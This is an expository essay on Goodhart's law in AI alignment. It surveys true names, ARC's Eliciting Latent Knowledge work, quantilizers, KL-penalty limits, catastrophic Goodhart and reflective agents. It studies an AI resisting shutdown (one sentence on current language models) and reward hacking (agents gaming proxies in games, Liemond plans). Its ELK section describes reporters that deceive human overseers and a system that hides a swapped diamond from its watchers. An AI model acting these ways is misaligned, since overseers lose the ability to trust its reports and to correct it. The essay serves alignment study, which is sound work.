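Another reader objected that engineers can neither reach zero mutual information nor verify it. Almost any physical connection between two parts of a device leaves some trace, and engineers can only estimate mutual information from finite samples. Suppose someone flips two unrelated fair coins three times each, and both come up heads, heads, tails. In that sample each coin predicts the other perfectly, and the estimated mutual information is 0.918 bits, which happens to match the figure for the leaking device.

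Wentworth replied that Goodhart's law is a problem of generalization, not approximation. A proxy that is slightly wrong everywhere does little harm, however hard anyone optimizes for it. To see why, let U(x) be the true utility of an option x and V(x) its score on the proxy, and suppose that the two never differ by more than e. Let a be the option with the highest true utility and b the one with the highest proxy score. Then:

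U(b) ≥ V(b) − e ≥ V(a) − e ≥ U(a) − 2e

The first and last steps hold because the proxy is never off by more than e, and the middle step holds because b has the highest proxy score. So choosing by the proxy loses at most 2e compared with the best choice.

Suppose the judge at a pumpkin contest has a scale that can be wrong by up to 1 kilogram in either direction. The heaviest pumpkin weighs 300 kilograms, but the scale shows 299. The scale shows 299.1 for a pumpkin that weighs 298.1 kilograms, so that pumpkin wins despite being 1.9 kilograms lighter than the heaviest. The winner can never be more than 2 kilograms lighter than the heaviest pumpkin, however many the judge weighs.

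A second scale is exact except for one pumpkin in a million, for which it shows 1,000 kilograms too much. Its average error is 1 gram. It is the better scale for a contest with ten pumpkins. With five million pumpkins, it is almost certain to misread at least one, and that pumpkin will win even if it weighs 5 kilograms. The second scale is better by the average-case standard, but a judge who picks the top reading out of millions should prefer the first.

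Small errors everywhere are therefore tolerable under optimization, but large errors on rare cases are not. This distinction is harder to apply to definitions than to scales, because a yes-or-no definition can't be slightly wrong about a case. Its mistakes can still be small in the sense that they do little harm. If a supermarket's definition of ripeness also admits tomatoes that are one day short of ripe, growers may send it plenty of them, and its customers will hardly notice. If the definition also admits green tomatoes painted red, the supermarket has a problem even if nobody has painted one yet.

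The bound also covers only a single choice, and small errors can add up over many choices. Suppose a device leaks 0.001 bits about a 128-bit key with every message. After 128,000 messages, it could have revealed the whole key. The engineers therefore have to set their tolerance for the total leakage over the key's lifetime.

The reader who had raised the objection wasn't satisfied, because no finite sample can show that the mutual information is within e of zero either. Wentworth answered that engineers don't have to measure a device from the outside as if they knew nothing about it. No method can tell for every possible program whether it will ever stop, but programmers regularly write programs that do. Someone else suggested a lead wall thick enough to reduce the radio signal to any tolerance the engineers chose. These are good answers for equipment that people design from parts they understand,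 but they are less convincing for neural networks, which are produced by training and whose inner workings researchers only partly understand.

### What makes a name true

The 2e bound requires the error to be small on every case, including those that nobody has looked at. Checking more cases can't establish this, so we need another reason to expect it. Wentworth's reason is that true names have robust relationships with each other. The stretch of a spring measures force, but only within a certain range. Physicists trust the concept of force beyond that range because force equals mass times acceleration in an enormous variety of experiments. If a spring and an accelerating mass give different values for the same force, they can tell that the spring has stretched too far. For mathematical concepts such as information, the evidence for such relationships comes mostly from proofs.

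The alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant doubted that robustness to optimization is what makes something a true name. He thought it was more likely a consequence of being one. He gave the example of inertia, whose true name is not "it is robust to people trying to push it." Wentworth basically agreed, but added that robustness might be sufficient for something to be a true name.

If Garrabrant is right, surviving attacks is weak evidence that a definition is a true name unless someone can also explain why it survived. The definition of knowledge as justified true belief went a long time without a famous counterexample, until Gettier provided one in a paper only a few pages long. A proof that no calculation on Y can reveal anything about X is better evidence than a list of failed attacks.

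No one yet knows whether concepts like agency and deception have true names. Mutual information shows that some concepts do, and Wentworth lists others that began as vague intuitions, among them temperature, pressure and probability. But Williamson suspects that no correct analysis of "know" exists, and decades of attempts haven't proved him wrong. The successful formulations also differ from the original ideas. In the technical sense, a page of random letters contains more information than a page of poetry, which is not what most people mean by the word. A reader of Wentworth's essay suggested that a search for the true name of one thing usually ends with the true name of something else. If so, finding a true name is a demanding kind of explication, in which the replacement must be useful and also hold up under optimization. Researchers who found a robust formulation close to the idea of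 deception would still have to check whether it rules out the deceptions they were worried about.

### A diamond and a camera

If we want definitions and methods that never fail badly, we need a rule about which failures count. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) adopt a strict one in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group. The report is about getting an AI system to reveal what it knows when people can't check for themselves.

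Its main example is an AI system that controls a building full of machinery to protect a diamond. The system predicts what a camera in the room will show after each of many possible action sequences, then carries out the sequence whose predicted video people like best. One sequence might stop a thief, while another might let the thief swap the diamond for a convincing fake. Both lead to a video of a diamond on its pedestal. But in the second case the system predicted the video correctly because it had predicted the fake, so in some sense it contains the information that the diamond is gone. Christiano and colleagues want to train an additional component, the reporter, to use this information to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

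"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" treats the problem as a game between a builder, who proposes a training method, and a breaker, who describes a situation in which it fails. The builder might begin by training the reporter on scenarios simple enough that people are sure of the right answers, hoping it will then answer honestly in harder ones.

The breaker imagines that the system makes its predictions with a Bayes net, a diagram of variables connected by probabilities, and that people think with a different Bayes net. The builder wants a reporter that translates from the first net to the second. But training could also produce a reporter that works out and gives the answer a person would believe after watching the video. In the simple scenarios the two reporters give the same answers, so the training data can't distinguish them. When the diamond is a fake that no person would notice, the second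 reporter answers that the diamond is still there.

Christiano and colleagues apply the worst-case standard to a training method rather than a definition. They don't expect a real AI system to reason with one tidy Bayes net, but such a system is neither contradictory nor physically impossible, so they don't allow the training method to fail in that case, "regardless of how likely that is".

In the next round, the builder has one person operate the machinery and try to fool another, and trains the reporter on the operator's answers. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits one, and the observer, who has thought of only three others, sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer gets the answer wrong in training. The breaker replies with a reporter that imitates an ideal observer who checks for all hundred flaws. It does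 as well in training as an honest reporter, but it fails if the system later tampers with the camera using a fact about transistors that no human knows.

More rounds followed, and ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which invited outsiders to join in, said that every method ARC's researchers had thought of so far had such a counterexample, though these situations "may or may not come up in practice". The breaker's long series of wins therefore doesn't imply that the methods would fail in a real system.

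Christiano and colleagues give two reasons for being so strict. They fear that a method that relies on people catching an AI system's tricks could stop working, perhaps with little warning, soon after the system becomes better than people at some important task. They also think the worst case may be easier to work on, because a researcher can invent a simple situation in an afternoon instead of waiting for an experiment.

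Christiano and colleagues accept unlikely failures as counterexamples, but only if the failures are clear. The breaker, who proposes the counterexample, has to argue that the AI system understands the question, gives an unambiguously wrong answer, and knows the answer is wrong, so borderline cases don't count. For example, if a system assembles a strawberry from scratch, they don't require it to have the right answer to "Is that really a strawberry?", though a philosopher might consider this an excellent test for a definition of "strawberry". They would sooner ask where the object came from. A strawberry from a plant, which grew from the seed of another plant, has an ordinary history that people can follow back to a time before the system did anything unusual. The assembled strawberry has no such history, and the system can report that without settling what counts as a strawberry.

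### One case may stand for many

Abram Demski's *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* describes a version of this game in which the builder can argue that a method will probably work, and can answer a counterexample by showing that it is too improbable to matter. If the builder's plan requires at least one of several coin flips to come up heads, the breaker can always object that they might all come up tails. With ten coins, the probability of that is 1 in 1,024, which may well be too high if the result would be a catastrophe, but with a billion coins it is small enough to ignore.

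However, Demski warns against judging a counterexample only by its own probability, because it may be obvious that the breaker could describe many more like it. A builder might reasonably dismiss a situation that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring. But if there are 500 equally likely situations of the same kind, and no two of them can occur together, the chance that one of them occurs is 5 percent.

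Gettier's story about the ten coins is a contrived counterexample to the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. The chance that a job applicant will ever be in exactly the position it describes is practically zero. But anyone can construct more cases by taking a justified but false belief, deducing a weaker claim from it, and making that claim true by luck. A definition changed to exclude only the ten-coin case would still fail on other cases constructed the same way.

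For the same reason, Demski wants the breaker to look for counterexamples that rule out as many similar proposals as possible. If the breaker can find only a fiddly technical objection, he considers that a good sign for the proposal. (Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, complained that in his experience the game leads people to give up on simple methods because of speculative dangers.)

How much a rare case matters also depends on what selects the cases. Buck Shlegeris, in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, distinguishes two situations that he thinks alignment researchers often confuse. If an AI system with harmful goals proposes actions and ten smart people check them for hidden dangers, the system will look for a harmful action that all ten miss. It is then no comfort that such actions are a tiny share of the possible ones.

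Training is different because gradient descent, which adjusts a neural network step by step to reduce its errors on the training examples, isn't aimed at producing a system with harmful goals. Shlegeris reasons that if half the systems it might produce are harmless, there is a 50 percent chance of getting a harmless one. The important question for training is therefore how common harmful systems are, not whether any exist.

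This distinction is useful, but it makes training sound safer than it may be. Gradient descent selects for low error even though it has no goals of its own, and a harmful system might have the lower error. In ARC's example, if the people who label the training data make even one mistake, the reporter that imitates people will copy it and score better than the honest one. Training would then favor the imitator even if honest reporters were more common to begin with. So researchers have to ask both how common harmful systems are and whether they score better than good ones.

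Someone who can't answer that question may prefer to assume the worst, as cryptographers do when they assume that an eavesdropper reads every message. A method that is acceptable in the worst case is also acceptable on average, because the average can't be worse than the worst case. But readers who discussed *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* disagreed about whether this is a realistic aim. One argued that worst-case guarantees are usually impossible in machine learning, since a system that learns from past examples can't make good predictions if the future can be arbitrarily different. Another agreed about predictions but hoped that a narrower goal might be achievable, such as a robot that never deliberately murders its owner. ARC's goal is narrow in the same way. Nobody can guarantee that the building will keep out every possible thief, but the reporter's answers could still reveal that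 the diamond is gone whenever the system has that information.

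## The case for limiting the optimization instead

If nobody can find definitions that survive unlimited optimization, people can keep imperfect ones and limit how hard anything optimizes for them. Demski leans this way in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*. He doesn't quite think Wentworth's search for true names is wrong, but he says it sounds like magic and finds it a bit restrictive. His example of good work is the quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from the highest-scoring few percent of ordinary options instead of always taking the top one. Its proxy fails under too much optimization pressure, but the theory defines "too much" exactly, so the agent can stay below that level.

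### Happiness without beauty

A limit helps only if moderate optimization does less harm than unlimited optimization. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed a model of this in 2020, and the philosopher Sven Neth explains and criticizes it in *Against Proxy Optimization*.

In the model, n numbers describe the state of the world. Each number measures a feature, such as the amount of happiness or beauty, and has a lowest possible value. True utility depends on all n features, while the proxy depends on only some of them. Raising any feature uses part of a limited budget. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if a process raises the proxy to its maximum, every feature the proxy leaves out falls to its lowest possible value.

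The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the proxy is at its maximum but some left-out feature is still above its lowest value. Lowering that feature a little doesn't change the proxy, and it frees part of the budget. Using that part on a feature the proxy counts would raise the proxy, so the proxy wasn't at its maximum.

The theorem supports Russell's observation about extreme values only where the features compete for one budget. Someone who grows as many tomatoes as possible will dig up the flower beds to make room, but has no reason to put the piano out of tune.

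Neth's example has two features, happiness x and beauty y. Neither can go below 0, the budget requires 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and true utility is x + y. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone.

Suppose the world starts at x = 3 and y = 3, with a true utility of 6. Since 2^3 + 2^3 = 16, there is some budget left, and x can rise to 3.58 while y stays at 3. True utility is then 6.58, close to the best possible value of 6.64. From there on, more happiness means less beauty. At x = 4, beauty is down to 2 and true utility is back to 6. The proxy reaches its maximum when y = 0:

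2^x + 2^0 = 20, so x = log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25

True utility is now only 4.25. The last quarter of a unit of happiness cost two units of beauty.

If the world starts at x = 2 and y = 2 instead, maximizing the proxy leads to the same final state but raises true utility from 4 to 4.25. That is slightly better than doing nothing, but stopping at x = 4 and y = 2 would have raised true utility to 6.

Neth also uses this second starting point to challenge Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's claim that optimization is guaranteed to go too far eventually under a condition called Compactness. (Roughly, the condition requires that moving in one direction forever must eventually either exceed the budget or push utility below any given level.) But their theorem only shows that the harm can be as large as you like if some left-out feature can fall far enough. If beauty could fall to −10, true utility would end at about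 −5.7. With a floor of 0, Compactness still holds, but the world that starts at (2, 2) ends up better off. Compactness also excludes every true utility function with a lower limit, although maximizing a proxy can clearly do harm in those cases too.

He proposes two conditions instead. Minimal Balance holds if, in every feasible state with the highest true utility, at least one left-out feature is above its lowest value. Maximizing the proxy then can't produce the best state. The example meets this condition because its best state has x = y ≈ 3.32. Actual Balance holds if some left-out feature starts above its lowest value, and every feasible state with that feature at its lowest value is worse than the starting state. Maximizing the proxy then gives a worse result than doing nothing. The start at (3, 3) meets this condition, because no state without beauty has a true utility above 4.25, but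 the start at (2, 2) doesn't.

Neth thinks Actual Balance is often plausible. A university department that maximizes its number of publications may do better research at first. But if its papers have no significance, its research is worse than it is today, however many papers it publishes.

Given the theorem, though, Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion, since it guarantees almost directly that maximizing the proxy leaves things worse than they were at the start. It is more useful as a question about a proxy, namely whether any amount of what the proxy counts could make up for losing all of something it leaves out. Even if the answer is clearly no, Neth's results don't show when the harm begins, because they are about the long run.

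### The best of a thousand

In the example, the proxy measures happiness correctly, and the trouble comes from what it omits. A definition that is wrong about rare cases causes a different problem, for which it is easier to calculate how much searching is too much.

Take again the definition that fails on one in a million cases, with failures that outscore every genuine case. Keeping the highest-scoring of a million cases selects a failure 63 percent of the time, but the risk falls to about 9.5 percent with a hundred thousand cases and 0.1 percent with a thousand. So the same definition might be good enough for choosing among a thousand cases but not among a million.

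Keeping the best of N random draws makes a case at most N times as likely to be chosen as a single draw does, because the case has only N chances to turn up. Someone who knows the failure rate can therefore work out how many draws are safe. If the failure rate is one in a million and the acceptable risk is one in 10,000, the limit is 100 draws. This holds even if failures always score highest, and the risk is lower if they don't.

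But many optimizers, such as a system that plans ahead or a burglar who studies a lock, work directly toward the best option instead of drawing cases at random. There are no draws to count, so limiting these optimizers requires another way to measure how hard they select.

### Picking from the top one percent

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer while she was at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *New paper* (2015), MIRI's announcement of her work, gives the example of an agent that maximizes its stock market winnings without regard for whether it causes a crash.

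A quantilizer starts with a base distribution of options, such as the trades that human traders make. It ranks these by the proxy, here the expected profit, and picks at random from the top fraction q. A 0.01-quantilizer picks from the top 1 percent. With q = 1 the agent trades as people do, and as q approaches 0 it gets closer to always making the trade with the highest expected profit among those that people would make.

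Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out the main property of quantilizers, which follows almost directly from the definition. Let D(a) be the probability of option a in the base distribution and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer picks it. The options in the top fraction have base probabilities that add up to q. The quantilizer picks only from these, so it divides each of their probabilities by q to make them add up to 1. (An option that straddles the cutoff gets only what is left over.) All other options get probability 0. So for every option:

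Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Now let c(a) be the harm that option a does, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all options gives:

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)c(a)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected harm, and the sum on the right is the expected harm of an option drawn from the base distribution. On average, a 0.01-quantilizer therefore does at most 100 times as much harm as the traders do.

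This is true whatever c is, so nobody has to define harm or list the ways a trade can go wrong. Demski admires this about quantilizers because every assumption is another chance to be mistaken. The guarantee meets the worst-case standard for what counts as harm, but it uses the average-case standard for how often ordinary options do harm.

Suppose one human trade in a million causes a crash that costs other people $2 million. A 0.01-quantilizer will cause such a crash in at most one trade in 10,000, even if those trades look more profitable than all others. For a quantilizer with q = 10⁻⁶, the upper limit on the probability of a crash is 1. If the crash trades do look the most profitable, they make up the entire top millionth, and the quantilizer causes a crash every time.

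In the base distribution, these crashes cost other people an average of $2 per trade. Taylor's guarantee, as Carey states it, is that the quantilizer's average true result is at least its average profit minus k/q, where k is the average hidden harm in the base distribution, here $2. With some invented figures for profit, this gives:

| q | Average profit | Most the harm can average | Guaranteed result |
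|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $250 | $20 | $230 |
| 0.01 | $500 | $200 | $300 |
| 0.001 | $900 | $2,000 | −$1,100 |

Going from the top 10 percent to the top 1 percent adds $250 of profit and up to $180 of harm, so it improves the guarantee. Going on to the top 0.1 percent adds $400 of profit but up to $1,800 of harm, which on these figures is too much optimization.

Taylor also proved that a quantilizer gives the best guarantee anyone can get from this information. For example, neither a 0.01-quantilizer nor keeping the best of 100 random human trades makes any trade more than 100 times as likely as it is among human trades. But on average, the quantilizer's pick is more profitable than about 99.5 percent of human trades, while the best of 100 is more profitable than about 99.0 percent.

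The 2e bound in the case for true names requires a proxy that is nearly right about every option, including those nobody has looked at. But a quantilizer's proxy can be badly wrong about some options, as long as people rarely choose the harmful ones.

### What the guarantee requires

Someone has to know how often the base distribution does harm, which is hard to establish for rare disasters. If one trade in a million causes a crash, there is still a 5 percent chance of seeing no crash in three million trades. *When to use quantilization* defends relying on human behavior on the grounds that teachers may forget to mention some possible failures, but should not leave out mistakes they often make themselves. This is reasonable for common mistakes, but it does little to help distinguish a one-in-a-million disaster from a one-in-a-billion one.

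The base distribution might also come from an AI model that imitates traders, since no record could include every trade a person might make. The guarantee is then relative to the model. A model could copy traders well on ordinary days and still make crash trades ten times as often as they do, which would make the quantilizer's limit ten times too low.

The inequality that limits rare disasters also limits rare successes, so safety reduces performance. Suppose a company wants a quantilizer to design a drug that only one human attempt in a billion would produce. With q = 0.001, it will succeed at most once in a million attempts. To make success likely, the company would need a q of about one in a billion. But if one human attempt in a million produces something disastrous, the guarantee offers no protection once q falls to one in a million. Quantilizers are therefore best suited to tasks that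 people already do fairly well and fairly safely.

The guarantee covers one decision, and the risks add up over many. If each trade has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a crash, an agent that makes 10,000 trades has a 63 percent chance of causing at least one. If an agent chooses each step of a ten-step plan with q = 0.1, each step can become ten times as likely as in the base distribution, and a particular sequence can become ten billion times as likely. Setting q for the whole plan would be safer. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* works out the mathematics for decisions in sequence, where the agent chooses a policy (a rule for what to do in each situation) and an unknown penalty affects its reward.

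Carey points out another weakness, which is that Taylor's guarantee assumes that whatever the proxy omits can only make an option worse, or at least can't make it better without limit. Suppose the most profitable 1 percent of trades each do $1,000 of hidden harm, while the others each do about $10.10 of hidden good. These effects cancel out on average, so a regulator who looked only at the average might conclude that human trading was harmless. But a 0.01-quantilizer would do $1,000 of harm with every trade. The regulator can avoid this mistake by counting the harm separately from the good, if she can tell them apart. Carey shows that when hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only imitating people has any guarantee. When hidden losses can't exceed a fixed amount, either imitation or plain maximizing has a better guarantee than a quantilizer.

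Carey also tried quantilizers in three computer games, with mixed results. In one, a simulated robot was supposed to hop forward without falling, but its proxy reward was how far it leaned forward, so an agent that maximized the proxy fell over. In a pinball game, the maximizer trapped the ball between two bumpers and scored points indefinitely. In the third, a car had to reach a finish line, but its proxy rewarded it for being far to the right, so it stayed on the hill to the right. To make his quantilizers, Carey took recordings of people playing the games, ranked them by the proxy, and trained neural networks to imitate only the top ones.

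The quantilizers did better than the maximizers in all three games, judged by the true goal. But a network that imitated all the recordings, without optimizing for the proxy, did somewhat better than the quantilizers at driving and pinball. The strictest quantilizer clearly beat imitation only in the hopping game. Pinball was the one game where Taylor's guarantee applied, and Carey had expected quantilizers to do best there. So the experiments support limiting optimization, but they are weaker evidence that limited optimization is better than none.

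Carey's method needs recordings that someone can rank, and there is no established way to turn a large AI system into a quantilizer. In a discussion on Forethought's newsletter, someone who has proposed a related approach, making AI systems risk-averse, called this an open problem.

### A penalty that misses rare failures

AI companies already limit optimization in a different way. To train a language model with reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer. The language model then learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Since the reward model is only a proxy, developers commonly subtract a penalty that grows as the language model moves away from its original behavior. They measure the distance by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

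KL = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/D(x))

Here D(x) is the probability that the original model gives answer x, and P(x) is the probability that the trained model does.

A quantilizer limits how much more likely each answer can become, but the KL divergence is an average over answers, and a large change to a rare answer may hardly affect it. Suppose the original model gives a terrible answer once in a million times, and training raises this to once in a hundred, while all other answers stay in proportion. The KL divergence is:

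0.01 × ln(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999999) ≈ 0.082

A 0.01-quantilizer makes every answer it keeps 100 times as likely, so its KL divergence from the original model is ln 100, or about 4.6. The trained model's divergence is much smaller, yet it gives the terrible answer one time in 100, while the quantilizer gives it at most one time in 10,000.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that how much harm this can do depends on how quickly large errors become rare. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above x falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the reward model overrates an answer by more than x points with probability 1/x². An error above 1,000 points then has a probability of one in a million. Training that raises this to one in a hundred adds at least 10 points to the average reward, with a KL divergence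 of 0.082, as before. An error above a million points has a probability of one in a trillion. Raising this to one in 100,000 also adds at least 10 points, but the KL divergence is only 0.00015. With ever larger errors, training can get the same gain with a penalty as close to zero as you like.

If errors were not heavy-tailed, and the probability of an error above x were instead e^−x, each of these changes would have a KL divergence of about 10. Large errors would then be so improbable that the penalty would outweigh the gain unless developers made the penalty very weak.

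With heavy-tailed errors, some trained models therefore get an enormous reward and almost no penalty while their answers are no better than the original model's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. But they also prove that if the errors are not heavy-tailed and are independent of the answers' true quality, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty lets true quality rise without limit.

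Their results apply to quantilizers too, because they also cover picking at random among options that score above a threshold. If the errors are heavy-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has far fewer extreme values, the highest scores come almost entirely from errors, so raising the threshold eventually yields options of only average quality. The limit on a quantilizer's harm would still hold, but a quantilizer with a very small q would do the task no better than picking at random from the base distribution.

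Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two public reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored thousands of random strings with both models, and ordinary generated text with the larger one. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, though the larger model's scores on random strings were ambiguous. They also searched for strings that the larger model would rate very highly. The best one they found was so improbable that using it 1 percent of the time would give a KL divergence of about 13, and doing so would raise the average reward by less than 0.03. They couldn't search all possible strings, so better ones may exist.

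But light tails don't guarantee safety if errors depend on quality, and Kwa and colleagues think they do in practice. Suppose a reward model is exactly right about very good and very bad answers but makes large random errors about mediocre ones. The highest scores may then go to mediocre answers that it happened to overrate. Kwa and colleagues suspect that some dependence of error on quality explains the decline in true quality that other researchers have found when a language model optimizes too hard for its reward.

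These results show that bad models with low penalties exist, but they don't show that training will find them. Developers can also avoid catastrophic Goodhart by bounding the reward. This works if large rewards are mostly errors, but it causes problems when extreme results matter. If a trading agent's reward can't fall below the reward for losing $1,000, the agent has no incentive to lose $1,000 rather than $1 million.

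### Stopping when things get worse

Setting a limit in advance requires an estimate of how harmful the base distribution is or how the errors behave. Neth considers a method he calls chill optimization, which requires neither. People choose the best proxy they can think of, optimize for it, and stop when true utility starts to fall. Then they look for a better proxy and repeat. They only have to tell whether things are getting better or worse, not measure true utility.

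Stopping early works well in the example with happiness and beauty. If happiness rises first and beauty falls only when the budget runs out, optimization stops at a true utility of about 6.58 for the world that starts at (3, 3) and about 6 for the one that starts at (2, 2). Both worlds would have ended at 4.25 without stopping.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed a more ambitious version, in which people keep changing the proxy so that it always includes the features where using more resources makes the most and the least difference to true utility. They proved that this leads to the best state if Compactness holds and all other features stay fixed. Neth objects that anyone who could measure all this would hardly need a proxy.

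Chill optimization requires much less, but Neth grants that even telling better from worse can be difficult. True utility may depend on things that nobody can measure, and harm may appear years later. Conditions may also be getting worse for an unrelated reason, such as a drought, while the optimization itself is doing good. He thinks the method is plausible for public policy, where a government that sees a program doing harm can usually end it, though legal or institutional obstacles may prevent this.

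An AI system may not be able to work out for itself when to stop optimizing. *All I know is Goodhart* considers an agent that knows only that fully maximizing its proxy would be worse than some default policy. This rules out many goals its designers might have had in mind, so the agent has a reason not to maximize the proxy. But one reader objected that the agent has learned only that one policy is bad, and could choose another that scores nearly as high and does as much harm. Another reader gave an example like Neth's and noted that even someone who knew there was exactly one missing feature, and that it competed for the same resources, couldn't calculate when to stop, because the answer depends on how valuable the feature is and how much of the budget is already in use.

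*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate in advance the point where further optimization starts to do harm, so developers of general-purpose AI systems need a principled limit instead of waiting for signs of trouble. That uncertainty is a good reason for caution, but it also makes a limit harder to choose, because developers can't be sure that a given limit lies below the point where harm starts. A quantilizer avoids this problem by comparing its options with ordinary behavior, but only if someone has a good estimate of how much harm ordinary behavior does.

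Waiting for signs of trouble is particularly risky when harm comes all at once. Beauty declines gradually in Neth's example, so there is time to react, but a trade may crash the market without warning. Stopping also requires an AI system that lets people switch it off. Neth mentions some evidence that current language models resist being shut down, though it is unclear how much of this is role-play. He thinks making systems accept shutdown is arguably easier than finding the best proxy for every situation.

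Even a system that never resists being stopped could keep people from noticing that anything is wrong. When the system in ARC's example lets a thief swap the diamond for a convincing fake, the people watching the video see no problem and have no reason to stop the system.

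## The case that a well-built system does not look for its own edge cases

People propose quantilizers and early stopping to restrain systems that would otherwise exploit flaws in their proxies. Some alignment researchers think a system needs such restraint only if it is badly built. They argue that an AI that really cared about diamonds would have no more reason than a jeweler to look for objects it would mistake for diamonds. It could then do well even if its idea of a diamond was wrong about some strange cases.

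A 2023 online discussion, *Do the safety properties of powerful AI systems need to be adversarially robust?*, began with someone asking where attacks on a system's definitions would come from. The questioner reasoned that a system trying to break its own safety properties is already unsafe, so its designers must have made their main mistake earlier. Attacks from outside were easy to explain, because some of ChatGPT's 100 million users were deliberately trying to make it misbehave, and rival AI systems might attack one another. But the questioner had no clear explanation for why training, or something inside the system itself, would push it toward its own edge cases.

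### A mother and two children

Turner, who complained about the builder and breaker game, has argued at length that a well-built system does not look for its own edge cases. In one of his examples, a mother wants her child to take school seriously. The child might want to work hard, or he might want to do whatever his mother would *evaluate* as working hard.

The first child's best plan is the one that would get the highest evaluation. If he can get credit by leaving open books on his desk, he has a reason to do it, and he will think of more such tricks as he gets cleverer. His mother therefore needs a standard that gives the right evaluation of every plan he could think of. The second child has no use for the open books, because they don't get any work done. He may be wrong about what hard work is and waste some evenings copying out notes, but he won't go looking for other cases where his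 idea of it fails.

Turner thinks of a value as a large collection of influences on decisions, not as a score to maximize. Someone who likes candy reaches for it when she sees it, plans to get some when she is hungry, and salivates when she hears the word "candy". If she stopped salivating at the word, she would still like candy. By contrast, a small change to a score can make a completely different option score highest.

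He grants that anyone who picks the option that looks best will tend to overrate it, an effect called the optimizer's curse, but he says that it comes in degrees. Suppose all the options are equally good, and the errors in judging them follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 point. The apparent best of three options is then overrated by about 0.85 points on average, and the apparent best of a million by about 4.9. Someone choosing among three research projects for next month can live with the first error. (If a few options have enormous errors, a large search does much worse than this.)

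Another participant in the discussion called humans an existence proof of a system that doesn't look for its own edge cases. Nobody's values would survive every possible attack, but people manage because they don't search for the cases they would misjudge most badly. If a genie offered you a 30,000-word book optimized to convince you that it solved AI alignment, you would have good reason to distrust the book before opening it.

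This is evidence that a creature with human abilities can get by with imperfect values. It is weaker evidence about much more capable systems, because people consider few plans, can carry out only some of them, and live among others who object when they go wrong.

### A search through plans

One answer in the discussion was that the attacker is the part of the system that makes plans. The example was an agent with three neural networks that chooses its actions by Monte Carlo tree search. Roughly, it works like this:

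1. An action network proposes actions that are likely to be good.
2. A world model predicts the situation that each action would lead to.
3. The agent repeats the first two steps from the predicted situations, so that possible futures branch like a tree.
4. A value network scores the outcomes.
5. The agent takes the action with the best expected score.

Suppose this agent's value network also gives points for "Liemonds", the participants' name for fakes that score as diamonds and are far easier to make in bulk. If the agent can produce 100 diamonds or 10,000 Liemonds, and each scores one point, it will choose the Liemond plan as soon as its search finds it, even though nothing in the agent is hostile to its designers.

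Even if only one plan in a thousand leads to Liemonds, a search through 5,000 independently drawn plans has a 99.3 percent chance of finding at least one that does.

The critic who gave this example couldn't think of any design that might far outperform humans without searching for such errors. He made an exception for the language models of the time, which he thought had no planning component and needed protection only from their users.

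### Who directs the search?

A defender of the position replied that a reflective agent, one that makes decisions about its own thinking, chooses how to use its planner as a tool. Such an agent would ask the planner for a route to a bar or a strategy for getting promoted. It would get plans for fooling its own value network only if it asked for the highest possible score, which it has no reason to do. Similarly, people who want a good plan don't hire someone to write the most convincing-looking plan possible.

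He also argued that an agent searching for diamonds won't come across Liemonds along the way. If it is unsure what diamonds are, it can look up the word or ask at a jewelry store, and what it learns will mostly be about diamonds. It would accept a Liemond if someone handed it one, but it would produce Liemonds only if it set out to make them.

The critic thought that this only made Liemonds harder to find, and that a good enough search would still find one. Suppose a million plans include 1,000 Liemond plans, and the agent's habits of thought hide all but five. The chance of finding one in 5,000 random draws, with replacement, falls from 99.3 percent to 2.5 percent. But with a million draws, it is back to 99.3 percent.

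The defender answered that the mix of plans the agent considers changes as it learns. An agent that studies how diamonds form will think of more plans for getting them, and each success makes it better at recognizing diamonds. This is enough only if the share of Liemond plans falls faster than the total number of plans grows, and neither of them had a way to measure that.

Turner has written a program for such an agent. It starts with an empty plan, considers five changes at a time, and keeps a change if it predicts that the change will lead to more diamonds. This is safer than searching every possible plan because it stays close to plans it already has. However, it still keeps whatever scores higher, so a long series of small improvements could end in Liemonds. Turner presents the program as preliminary and says it probably leaves a lot out.

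The defender accepted that the agent with the tree search optimizes for its value network, but the two participants disagreed about whether advanced agents have to work that way. They did agree that an agent would reject one kind of cheating. An agent that wants a million dollars could tamper with its own memory until it believed it had the money. But while planning, it can predict that it would end up with a false belief and no money, so it rejects the plan.

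Counterfeiting is different because the agent may have come out of training valuing counterfeit bills as much as real ones. If so, it can predict exactly what printing them would lead to and be satisfied with the result, and only the people who trained it would object.

So reflection protects an agent against what it would itself regard as mistakes, but not against a wrong idea of what to want. Another critic pointed out to Turner that an agent's idea of a diamond can differ from its programmer's whether the agent cares about diamonds directly or about the score from a separate judge. The agent may think it has found a clever new way to make diamonds when the programmer would say it is exploiting an edge case.

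Turner doesn't think that a difference in values amounts to an attack. If he likes lattes and his child likes mochas, the child isn't searching for drinks that his father will dislike. Turner accepts that a large difference can amount to an attack, as between an AI system that pursues paperclips and people who want love. The system's best plans would then be bad for people, much as maximizing happiness used up the budget for beauty in Neth's example. His reply is fair for small differences between agents with limited ambitions, but a system that makes as many Liemonds as it can may leave little room for anyone else's plans.

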